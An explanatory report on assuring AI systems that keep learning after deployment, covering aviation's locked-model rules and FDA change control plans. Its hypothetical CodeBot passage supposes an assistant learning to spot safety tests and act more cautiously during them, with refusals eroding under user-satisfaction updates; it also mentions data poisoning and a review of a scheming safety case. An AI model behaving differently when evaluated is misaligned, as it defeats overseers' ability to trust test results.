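# Assurance of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

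## What a safety assessment assumes, and how deployed systems change

Assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For AI systems, this happens mostly before release. Developers, outside testers or regulators examine one version of the system, record their findings, and assume those findings describe what people will use. But many AI systems now change after release. Some store notes about their users, some rewrite the tools and instructions they work with, and a few adjust the model's weights. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes in use because experience updates something in it. Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment. When a system changes in these ways, evidence about the version that was tested may not hold for the version someone uses six months later.

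### From tests to release

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Because a checkpoint does not change, testers can examine it for as long as they need, and developers can restore it if a later version goes wrong. The assessed artifact is exactly what the safety evidence is about, either a set of weights or weights together with memory, tools and settings.

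*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives a simplified account of the usual procedure. A government testing institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and reports on its capabilities and risks. The developer then releases that model or holds it back. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of test: single-question benchmarks, longer conversations, tasks for agents (systems that act through tools) and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers also test variants of the model, such as a copy without its harmlessness training.

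Test results alone do not show that a system is safe, so engineers in several industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, using a road-sign detector in a self-driving car as the worked example. Engineers first define the scope, which covers the detector's role in the car, the surroundings it will work in and the hazards there. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on the detector, and then justify the data, the training, the checks on unfamiliar inputs and finally the installation in the vehicle.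 The finished case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence.

Each claim also comes with a context and a set of assumptions, and Paterson and colleagues state explicitly that the argument holds only while these do. The context of a detector's safety case includes the detector's weights, whether or not anyone listed them. The method is mainly for models that developers train offline on data collected beforehand, so the weights are fixed before the detector goes into the car.

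This dependence is a problem for an operator who wants to update a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how a compressed model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off after release, all of which refer to one specific set of stored numbers. If the operator changes those numbers, all of this evidence describes a model that is no longer in service. On this account, the main burden of continual learning in deployment is lost certification rather than computing time.

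### The same over time, the same for everyone

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two assumptions behind releasing a system on the basis of test results. Temporal invariance means that a given input produces the same distribution of outputs on any day after release. User invariance means that it does so for every user. The definitions refer to distributions because language models choose their outputs partly by chance, so the wording of an answer may vary between attempts even when the odds stay constant. If both assumptions hold, one round of testing can represent all later use. The 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* similarly points out that many techniques for evaluating a model and for shaping its behaviour (alignment) assume a single static base model.

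Monitoring after release may not close the gap, because developers calibrate their monitoring tools on the released checkpoint. These tools include filters on inputs and outputs and, for some developers, monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a monitor calibrated this way may raise false alarms over inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that appeared only later.

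A common safeguard is to use a locked model, whose weights change only when the developer releases a new version. This protection is limited because a system can store information during use that changes its later answers, even though its weights stay the same.

### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore sort systems by which part of them experience changes. Experience changes nothing in a frozen system, which treats each query independently of earlier ones. The road-sign detector is an example, since what it saw yesterday has no effect on how it classifies a sign today.

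In-context learning happens within one session. The system keeps earlier turns in its context window, the text a model processes to produce its next output. If a ChatGPT user asks for British spelling at the start of a conversation, later answers will tend to use it. With memory features off, a new session starts without that request.

Storage-based learning, also called persistent memory, survives the end of the session. The system writes information to an external store and reads it back later, while its weights stay fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a feature, called "auto memory", which takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (The Information, November 2026). Agents that edit their own files or collect written "skills" also belong at this level.

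In parameter-based learning, experience after deployment changes the system's own parameters. The clearest commercial examples are narrow. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, a machine-vision company, has developed a deep-learning feature that adapts to changing production environments. "Parameters" here includes how the models inside a system connect, so an agent that rewrites its own architecture counts as a parameter-based learner even if its central language model is locked.

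Real products combine these levels. An agent with a memory store learns both within and between sessions, and some retrieval systems fall between storage and parameters because they update the index they use to search.

One piece of notation covers all four cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by an internal state *z*, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights. They number states by session and turn, but a single counter *n* of interactions is enough to show the idea. The system's output *y* to an input *x* comes from the distribution

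*p*(*y* | *z*ₙ, *x*)

and each interaction then moves the state on. If U stands for the update rule and *r* for feedback from users or tools,

*z*ₙ₊₁ = U(*z*ₙ, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *r*ₙ).

A frozen system keeps its initial state, so *z*ₙ = *z*₀ for every *n* and the output depends only on the input. Testing before release samples from *p*(*y* | *z*₀, *x*), which is also the distribution that users of a frozen system will face. Users of a learning system face *p*(*y* | *z*ₙ, *x*), so the test results still support a safety claim only if somebody can show that the difference between *z*₀ and *z*ₙ does not matter for that claim.

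A system's outputs also influence its later inputs. A user reacts to an answer, or an agent calls a tool and receives the result as its next input. Two copies of the same release can therefore diverge, partly because of their own earlier behaviour.

Retesting after every update can work for a narrow system with a few well-defined tasks, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. A rough calculation supports their view. If a million people each had a memory store that changed once a day, there would be about thirty million new states in a month, and each would need tests across a very wide range of tasks.

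### How a coding assistant's tests go out of date

Barez illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If CodeBot's weights stay fixed, these findings hold until the developer releases a second version. If CodeBot instead learns in use, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion.

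The capability finding goes out of date because the assistant learns from its conversations. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, although nobody intended this.

The refusal finding goes out of date because of what the learning rule rewards. Users sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses, and most of those who do are professionals with good reasons or developers in a hurry. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, the assistant learns that pushback usually comes from a legitimate user. Over thousands of interactions it refuses less, even without an attack.

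Each of these changes makes the other more dangerous. At release, a malicious user who got past a refusal would have received little useful help. Six months later, the refusal is easier to get past and the help behind it is better. A tester who repeated only the refusal questions would not detect that the help had improved. Barez adds that CodeBot might come to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. Frequent retesting could encourage this, because the model would also learn from the tests.

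CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the erosion of its refusals depends on the developer choosing user satisfaction as the learning signal. The nearest evidence comes from one-off training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on specific misaligned behaviours produced misalignment in much broader contexts. In another case they cite, rewards for a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. They consider it plausible that learning in use could have similar effects, which is a fair reading, though the evidence is still indirect.

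Safe behaviour could also disappear through a known mechanism, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities or behaviour as it trains on new material. Barez points out that refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, with no separation from the weights that learning alters. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of assistants that take in new facts from their users, learning by weight update lowered retention by three to four points on facts that the updates had not touched. That figure concerns factual recall and is not a reliable guide to the rate of safety loss. The loss may also be deliberate. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists the poisoning of training data by malicious users alongside the accidental unlearning of safety training.

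Drift is the broader term for a gradual change away from what the testers assessed, either in the system's own behaviour or in the data it receives. CodeBot's behaviour drifts, but data can also drift while a model's weights stay fixed, and this can take a locked model outside the context of its own safety case. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) gives an example from the manufacturer Bosch, where the factory data covered 25 product configurations over five years. A model that had learned only the early configurations would later face unfamiliar ones. Keeping all the sensor data and repeatedly retraining on it is often impractical at that volume. In the study, continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

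### Who makes the update, and who receives it

Developers have always replaced old models with new ones. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, and Barez stresses that training and use stay separate throughout. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both these releases and one-off fine-tuning started by a user from their definition of continual learning for general-purpose systems, because neither adapts the system to experience continuously and automatically.

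Periodic retraining can be frequent enough to resemble continuous learning. The coding tool Cursor has retrained its model on live user data as often as every five hours. For assurance, how often a model is retrained probably matters less than whether there is a checkpoint someone can test before users receive it. Periodic retraining provides one, but a system that updates its weights while serving users may not.

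Whether all users share one learner also matters. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* considers an assistant for a university, a company or a public administration that has to follow changing rules and learns them from the people it serves. Once the assistant writes a fact into its weights, every later answer can draw on it, so one false claim can mislead everybody. A shared learner breaks temporal invariance but leaves user invariance largely intact, and testers still have a single current version to examine. Separate learners break both invariances, and although a bad lesson then stays with the user who taught it, the number of versions grows with the number of users.

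Changes also differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An operator can correct or delete an item in memory without retraining the model. For this reason, *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, argues that weight updates should be rarer and surrounded by regression tests (repeat tests for lost abilities). According to Barez, there is no reliable way yet to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Barez does not count memory as continual learning, though others disagree.

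### What is in use in late 2026

General-purpose AI systems now do most of their learning after release in text. *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026), from Engram, a company that works on memory for AI agents, describes notes, wikis and skill files as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code keeps notes.

Engram's experiments show how weights and notes can change on separate schedules. The company used reinforcement learning to train models to use a fixed set of notes well, and accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three sets of office and legal tasks. The notes then kept changing, and after 23 million tokens of edits (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), a model trained once still outperformed an untrained one. The experiments measured accuracy and cost, but not whether a safety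 finding would still hold after that much editing.

No widely used general-purpose model is publicly known to update its weights while it serves users. In January 2026 Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models and was probably some way off. In June, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* still described current language models as largely static, and attributed this to catastrophic forgetting. Developers say little about how often they update the models behind their products, so this picture may be incomplete. Updating weights during use may also turn out to be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next paradigm* (2026), sets out the argument that if models learn well enough within very long contexts, nobody will need to write the lessons back into the weights. Even then, behaviour would change with experience, and a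 certificate for the weights would not cover that change.

### Ways to respond

Regulators, engineers and researchers have proposed seven main approaches. The strictest is to freeze the system, approving only locked models and assessing each new version from scratch. A regulator can instead authorise changes in advance by approving a change control plan along with the product. This document lists the permitted changes and how the manufacturer will make and test each one. Developers who release often may prefer staged updates, in which every change must pass set tests, reaches users in steps and can be reversed.

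Other approaches allow a system to keep learning in use. Bounded adaptation confines learning to certain components or to a fixed range of outputs. Another approach gathers evidence about the learning procedure instead of the individual model. This procedure is the rule, data flow and checks that turn experience into a changed system. Operators can also watch for drift against a reference, which is a fixed version, data set or performance level. When necessary, they re-baseline by assessing the current state and making it the new reference. The newest proposal, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, is to forecast how a system will develop from the experiences it is likely to have. Supporters of these approaches disagree about how far test results for one version apply to the next, and about whether memory and self-modification count as changes to the assessed system. They also disagree about whether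 a frozen model is safer, and whether rules written for a finished model can govern one that keeps changing.

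## Freeze the system: the case for approving only locked models

The simplest way to keep safety evidence valid is to approve one version of a system and keep it from changing during use. Civil aviation regulators are the main supporters of this rule.

The case for approving only locked models begins with the kind of evidence available. Engineers who write ordinary flight software can trace the code back to its requirements, and can often use that link to explain why a small change is harmless. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that the designer of a neural network cannot trace its thousands of weights to higher-level requirements. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from testing, and if the weights change, nobody can argue from the design that the old results still hold.

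Locking also helps investigators. When a locked model misreads a runway, they can load the same version, feed it the recorded inputs and reproduce the failure. If the model has kept learning, they also need a copy of its exact state at that moment, which may not exist. Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that continued learning makes the cause harder to establish, because the fault could lie in the original training, the later learning or the interaction between them.

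Finally, every user of a locked release has the version that testers examined. A fault that one operator reports is a warning to all the others, and the manufacturer can look up who has that version and withdraw it. A continuously learning model may have no version to withdraw. Barez asks whether such a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. The drawback of uniformity is that a fault in a locked release is present in every copy.

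### Configuration management

Aviation puts these ideas into practice through configuration management, which means knowing exactly what a product consists of and controlling every change to it. Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera system that uses a neural network to help pilots line up with a runway. The process has five steps:

1. Engineers list every item that affects the system's behaviour and give each one a unique identifier. The list includes the weights, the code that prepares the images, the code that acts on the network's output, the camera, the processor and the settings. They also record the training data and training code, so that they can investigate how the weights came about.
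2. They declare one approved set of items to be the baseline. For each file they compute a checksum, a short value derived from the contents that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file changes. Test reports and safety analyses refer to this baseline.
3. Anyone who wants a change submits a request. Engineers work out which requirements, tests and safety arguments it affects, repeat the affected work and obtain approval. Only then does the changed version become the new baseline.
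4. The manufacturer and the operators record which version each aircraft carries, along with its known problems and approved repairs.
5. Auditors compare the product with the records. When a technician loads the software, the checksum confirms whether the file is the approved one.

Regulators do not repeat the full test programme on every aircraft that leaves the factory. A type certificate approves a design, and each aircraft then receives an airworthiness certificate on the basis that it matches that design and is in a condition for safe operation. Tests on a few early aircraft count as evidence about later ones because they all match the same design. If an aircraft stops matching, the evidence no longer covers it, even if the change was an improvement. The FAA therefore requires an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate to go through certification again before it can incorporate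 AI.

Learning in flight would defeat most of these steps. The weights would fail their checksum after the first update, and the update would take effect before any engineer had analysed it. An airline with 300 aircraft, each flying four times a day and updating its network after every flight, would produce 1,200 unreviewed versions a day.

### What aviation regulators allow

The first version of the FAA's roadmap, released in August 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer can assure learned AI during design, and the aircraft's normal safety programme then monitors it in service. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning AI, so assurance would have to address the learning itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic. The agency is concerned that a system could pick up inaccurate lessons,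 or lessons that do not generalise, and so weaken its original safety profile. Such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The FAA has therefore not ruled out approving learning systems, but it has no accepted method for doing so. The roadmap does not create new certification rules, and the agency intends to update it. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but it acknowledges that the detailed guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate.

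The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a similar limit. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers only offline learning in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. It explicitly excludes online learning, EASA's term for learning that continues in operation. The paper gives applicants an early view of what EASA is likely to expect, ahead of formal rules.

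Freezing a model is not enough to satisfy EASA. Aviation components are graded from A to E by how much harm their failure could do. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, where failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, only at level D, where the effects are minor.

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow learning in flight, because a developer can train a model with it in a simulator and then freeze the model.

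EASA is also drafting rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention online learning, so the explicit exclusion remains the one in the concept paper. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

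Industry is drafting a standard with the same restriction. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft limited to non-adaptive models trained offline on labelled data. The draft goes no higher than level C, which is for failures with major effects. The committee lists "preventing online learning" among the ways it limits risk. In the committee's view, a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, with a later issue to cover more techniques.

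These bodies agree closely that there is no accepted way to assure systems that keep learning, but their agreement is not evidence that such systems cause more accidents. There is little operating experience to compare, although research aircraft have flown with controllers that adapt in flight.

### When conditions change

Critics object that a locked model becomes outdated as the world changes. Barez's CodeBot, if trained in January and then frozen, would have no information about software libraries released in March. It could also repeat a mistake on a user's code after the user had corrected it a hundred times. In a safety-critical product, leaving a known mistake in place until the next release is itself a hazard.

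Defenders of locking reply that each release is frozen but development can continue. Under the FAA's approach, a designer may record data in service, train the model further on it and deploy an updated version, provided it goes through safety assurance. Engineers can also use the data to detect deficiencies quickly and judge how urgently to correct them.

Defenders also expect developers to plan for change. The FAA asks them to consider, before approval, the range of conditions the system will meet over its life. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions a machine-learning component must handle, such as ranges of weather and geography. If conditions later move outside that range, the operator has a recognised safety problem and can deal with it as it would with a problem in any other equipment. EASA also suggests that aviation authorities ask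 applicants how they will detect drift in the data after deployment.

This reply is convincing for a runway detector, whose surroundings change slowly and in ways that engineers can largely list. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list the full range of requests it will receive. Another difficulty, which the FAA accepts, is that having to assure each update limits how often developers can release one. If an assessment takes six months and conditions change every month, users will always have an outdated model. The FAA wants assurance methods for revisions to be proportionate, which could shorten the delay, and the US medical-device regulator goes further by approving some future changes in advance.

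### Systems that are only partly locked

The second objection is that few deployed AI systems are fully locked. Assistants with fixed weights may still store memories, gain new tools or receive new instructions from their developers.

Even a careful developer can leave the boundary of the system unclear. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search for any credible doubt that could overturn the conclusion.

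The reviewers could not establish which system the case covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model together with its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (the surrounding software that lets a model carry out tasks). This affects how much can be concluded from the tests, since a model with tools and accumulated context may be able to do things that the tested version could not. The setting was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

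Barrett and colleagues also recommended that reviewers ensure any safety case states and justifies how long it is valid. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the model and its test results, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test will not reach that capability either. The reviewers were uneasy about this because some of the abilities that the case assumes to be absent are commercially useful. For example, developers are working to improve assistants' understanding of their own situation because it makes them better products. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

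This review is limited because the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. They judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind may also have a fuller description of the system that it did not publish. But the reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for the field and attributed its gaps to the state of the field as a whole, so it is unlikely that most other developers have published a clearer boundary.

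Two failures in conventional software show how much can depend on a system's peripheral items. Barrett and colleagues cite both to make a different point, that severe harm does not require stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its product's configuration content, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Knight had installed its new code on only seven of eight servers, the kind of mismatch that a configuration audit should catch.

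Defenders of locking can accept all of this and answer that it calls for better configuration management. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has a suitable unit for this, the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of models and the data processing they need to run, which engineers assure as a single entity. The developer of an AI assistant could draw a similar boundary around the weights, standing instructions, tools and search index. The developer would then have to switch off persistent memory or erase it after each session, and users would lose a feature that many of them want.

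A more permissive version would let stored data change while the software that reads it stays fixed. Airliners already update their navigation databases, which hold the positions of runways and routes, every 28 days without a new aircraft certificate. But suppliers check each database before an aircraft loads it, and the contents follow a fixed format. An AI assistant writes its own memories during use, often as free text, and a stored note can act as an instruction the next time the assistant reads it. The precedent would apply to memory only if a person or a reliable check examined each entry before the assistant acted on it.

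## Authorise changes in advance: change control plans for medical devices

A manufacturer that changes a medical device usually needs the regulator's permission again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans so that developers do not have to submit a new application for every retrained model. Once the FDA has authorised a plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The authorisation then covers the version that the FDA reviewed and later versions made under the plan, which do not exist yet.

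### From discussion paper to law

The FDA introduced the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the proposal held developers accountable for how their systems performed in real use and required a new approval if the intended use changed. At that stage, a plan had two parts: "pre-specifications", which listed the changes, and a protocol for making them. In January 2021 the agency promised formal guidance.

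Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements and to require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The final text stayed close to the draft. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considered the most noteworthy difference to be the wider scope, which now covers AI in general and not only machine learning. The FDA also added a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version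 control*).

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025. It keeps the three-part plan and applies to the same three routes to market. It still has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The FDA's web page for the new version lists no differences from the December 2024 text. Both versions are recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

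### What a plan contains

Under the December 2024 text, a plan's description of modifications lists every planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining on new data, support for more scanners or cameras, and better performance for a group of patients within the approved population. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

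The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new data. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model, and the test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. The manufacturer must also define the reference standard, the best available way of establishing the right answer for each case, such as a diagnosis agreed by several specialists.

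The retraining component identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a date, a set amount of new data or an observed drift in the data.

For performance evaluation, the manufacturer sets the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each modified device with the original and with the most recent version, which helps catch a slow decline over many small updates. If a modified device fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

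Update procedures cover installation, new labelling, notices to users and monitoring after release. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The third part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device with each change against the device without any changes, and sets out the benefits and risks. The manufacturer also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, adding support for a new camera and retraining the model might each be harmless alone, but the retrained model might perform worse on images from that camera.

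### One change from plan to release

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters into the machine. When the FDA authorises the device, the manufacturer has too little data on patients with a particular condition. It plans to retrain the model for these patients once it has more data, and to tailor the model to individual sites. It aims to keep the variability of two settings, the volume of air per breath and the volume per minute, within a stated percentage.

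After authorisation, the manufacturer collects the new data and retrains the model. It then uses the pass marks in the protocol to check the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and against adverse events that wrong settings could cause. The model passes, so the manufacturer revises the labelling to explain how the model now takes account of local experience and installs the update only at the sites concerned. It documents the change in its quality system, the internal procedures that govern how it designs and makes devices. It does not need to send the FDA a new application.

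In a second version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the same model for the same patients but uses a different reference standard because it cannot use the one named in the protocol. This change needs a new application, even though the plan lists the retraining and the model may be just as good. The FDA had agreed to the retrained model before seeing it because it knew how the manufacturer would test the model, and the manufacturer did not run that test.

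The FDA's other examples draw the boundary in similar places:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A claim that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a thermographic camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
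| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

The intensive-care monitor is the most relevant example for learning systems because it gained an ability unexpectedly. The manufacturer retrained the model to improve it at one task, and the model also became able to predict instability. The change control plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to add a claim that the monitor predicts instability.

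### Automatic updates and differences between sites

In principle, a plan can cover a device that keeps learning by itself. The FDA includes devices whose software installs model changes automatically (it also calls this "continuous learning") and devices that need a person to act or review. The manufacturer must state which method it will use and how often it expects to update the device. The FDA describes a range from once a year or less, which leaves a device mostly locked, to continuous adaptation during use.

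The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic changes, weighing the risks of the device, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can alter, and recommends that they consult the agency before applying. In all six of its hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change itself. A 2026 review, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, similarly concludes that a plan under the August 2025 guidance is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

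The testing and labelling requirements would also be hard to meet with unrestricted online learning. Each change has to pass its tests on hidden data before release, and the labelling has to describe the version in use. A device could probably meet these requirements if it trained a candidate model in the background, tested it automatically and installed it only after a pass. If the weights changed after every patient, there would be no time to test each change before it was used. The guidance therefore leaves room for automated retraining with a test before each release, but it gives no worked method for a model that changes while it serves patients.

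Updates may also differ between sites. The FDA calls these local adaptations. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify them and describe the adaptations in the labelling. Each site's version needs its own tests, and a small hospital might not have enough patients to test its version properly.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators agree common principles, also allows for automatic and local changes. But its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) warns that some countries may not permit changes specific to one institution or patient. It also asks manufacturers to consider how global and local updates interact. For example, a global update could undo an adjustment that a hospital relies on.

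### Few devices have a plan

Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 per cent) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports which parts of the plans were publicly available. Of the 43 plans, 90 per cent had a public list of modifications, 83 per cent a modification protocol, 74 per cent a plan for notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. All four elements were public for 31 plans (72 per cent). The FDA may have received fuller documents for the other twelve, but a hospital that buys one of those devices cannot find out in full from public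 information how its software may change.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Timing may explain part of it, because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024, late in the second year of their three-year study period. The extra work and delay may also discourage manufacturers. IMDRF acknowledges that a plan adds preparation time, makes the application harder to review and can delay a product's launch. It suggests that a manufacturer worried about delay could submit the plan later, with its first application for a change. A manufacturer that cannot yet predict its next improvements also has little to put in a plan.

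### The United Kingdom and Canada

British law does not yet provide for change control plans, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use, and draft regulations would introduce them. Chen (2026) reports that the MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May, through the World Trade Organization's notification portal. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* explains that the regulations would let manufacturers of software, including AI-enabled devices, define certain future changes in advance.

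The same draft would let devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia enter the British market without the UK's own conformity mark. If the foreign approval includes a change control plan, regulators would have to decide what they are relying on, since the device may have changed several times since anyone outside the company reviewed it. IMDRF says countries with such arrangements will need to consider this question.

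Canada's approach is similar to the American one. In 2023 Health Canada, the FDA and the MHRA jointly published five guiding principles for change control plans, and Health Canada's own guidance for machine-learning devices, issued in February 2025, also provides for them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a comparable exception in the Act for changes that a provider defines in advance.

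### Whether a plan assures future models

Supporters of these plans can argue that a later model is as well tested as one the regulator reviews directly. The FDA expects the manufacturer to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted. Because the manufacturer commits to its tests and pass marks beforehand, it cannot choose an easier test after seeing the results. If the manufacturer breaks the plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

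The manufacturer runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records. The FDA does not check this work before the manufacturer releases an update. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, the FDA wants a summary of the earlier updates, but it does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The agency has assessed only the original device, a list of changes and a method for testing them. The safety of any later model depends on whether the method was good enough and whether the manufacturer followed it.

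A change control plan can cover a substantial change to a system's design. In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Fibresolve together with such a plan. The software, from IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it uses version 1 when these details are missing.

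*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Of the 83 patients with the disease, version 2 identified 37 and version 1 identified 34. Version 2 also correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 per cent of the other patients, against 86.6 per cent for version 1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the protocol required only evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, and the results met this condition comfortably.

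The result is good evidence that the update did not seriously worsen performance on these patients. But the margin was wide. Version 1 detects 41 per cent of cases, so a fall of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds. The study also reused the patients whose results had supported the original authorisation, and registries and trials had collected their records between 2005 and 2018. Using the same group makes the comparison precise and avoids a new clinical study for every revision, but it provides no evidence about patients and scanners in 2026. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not an independent external validation.

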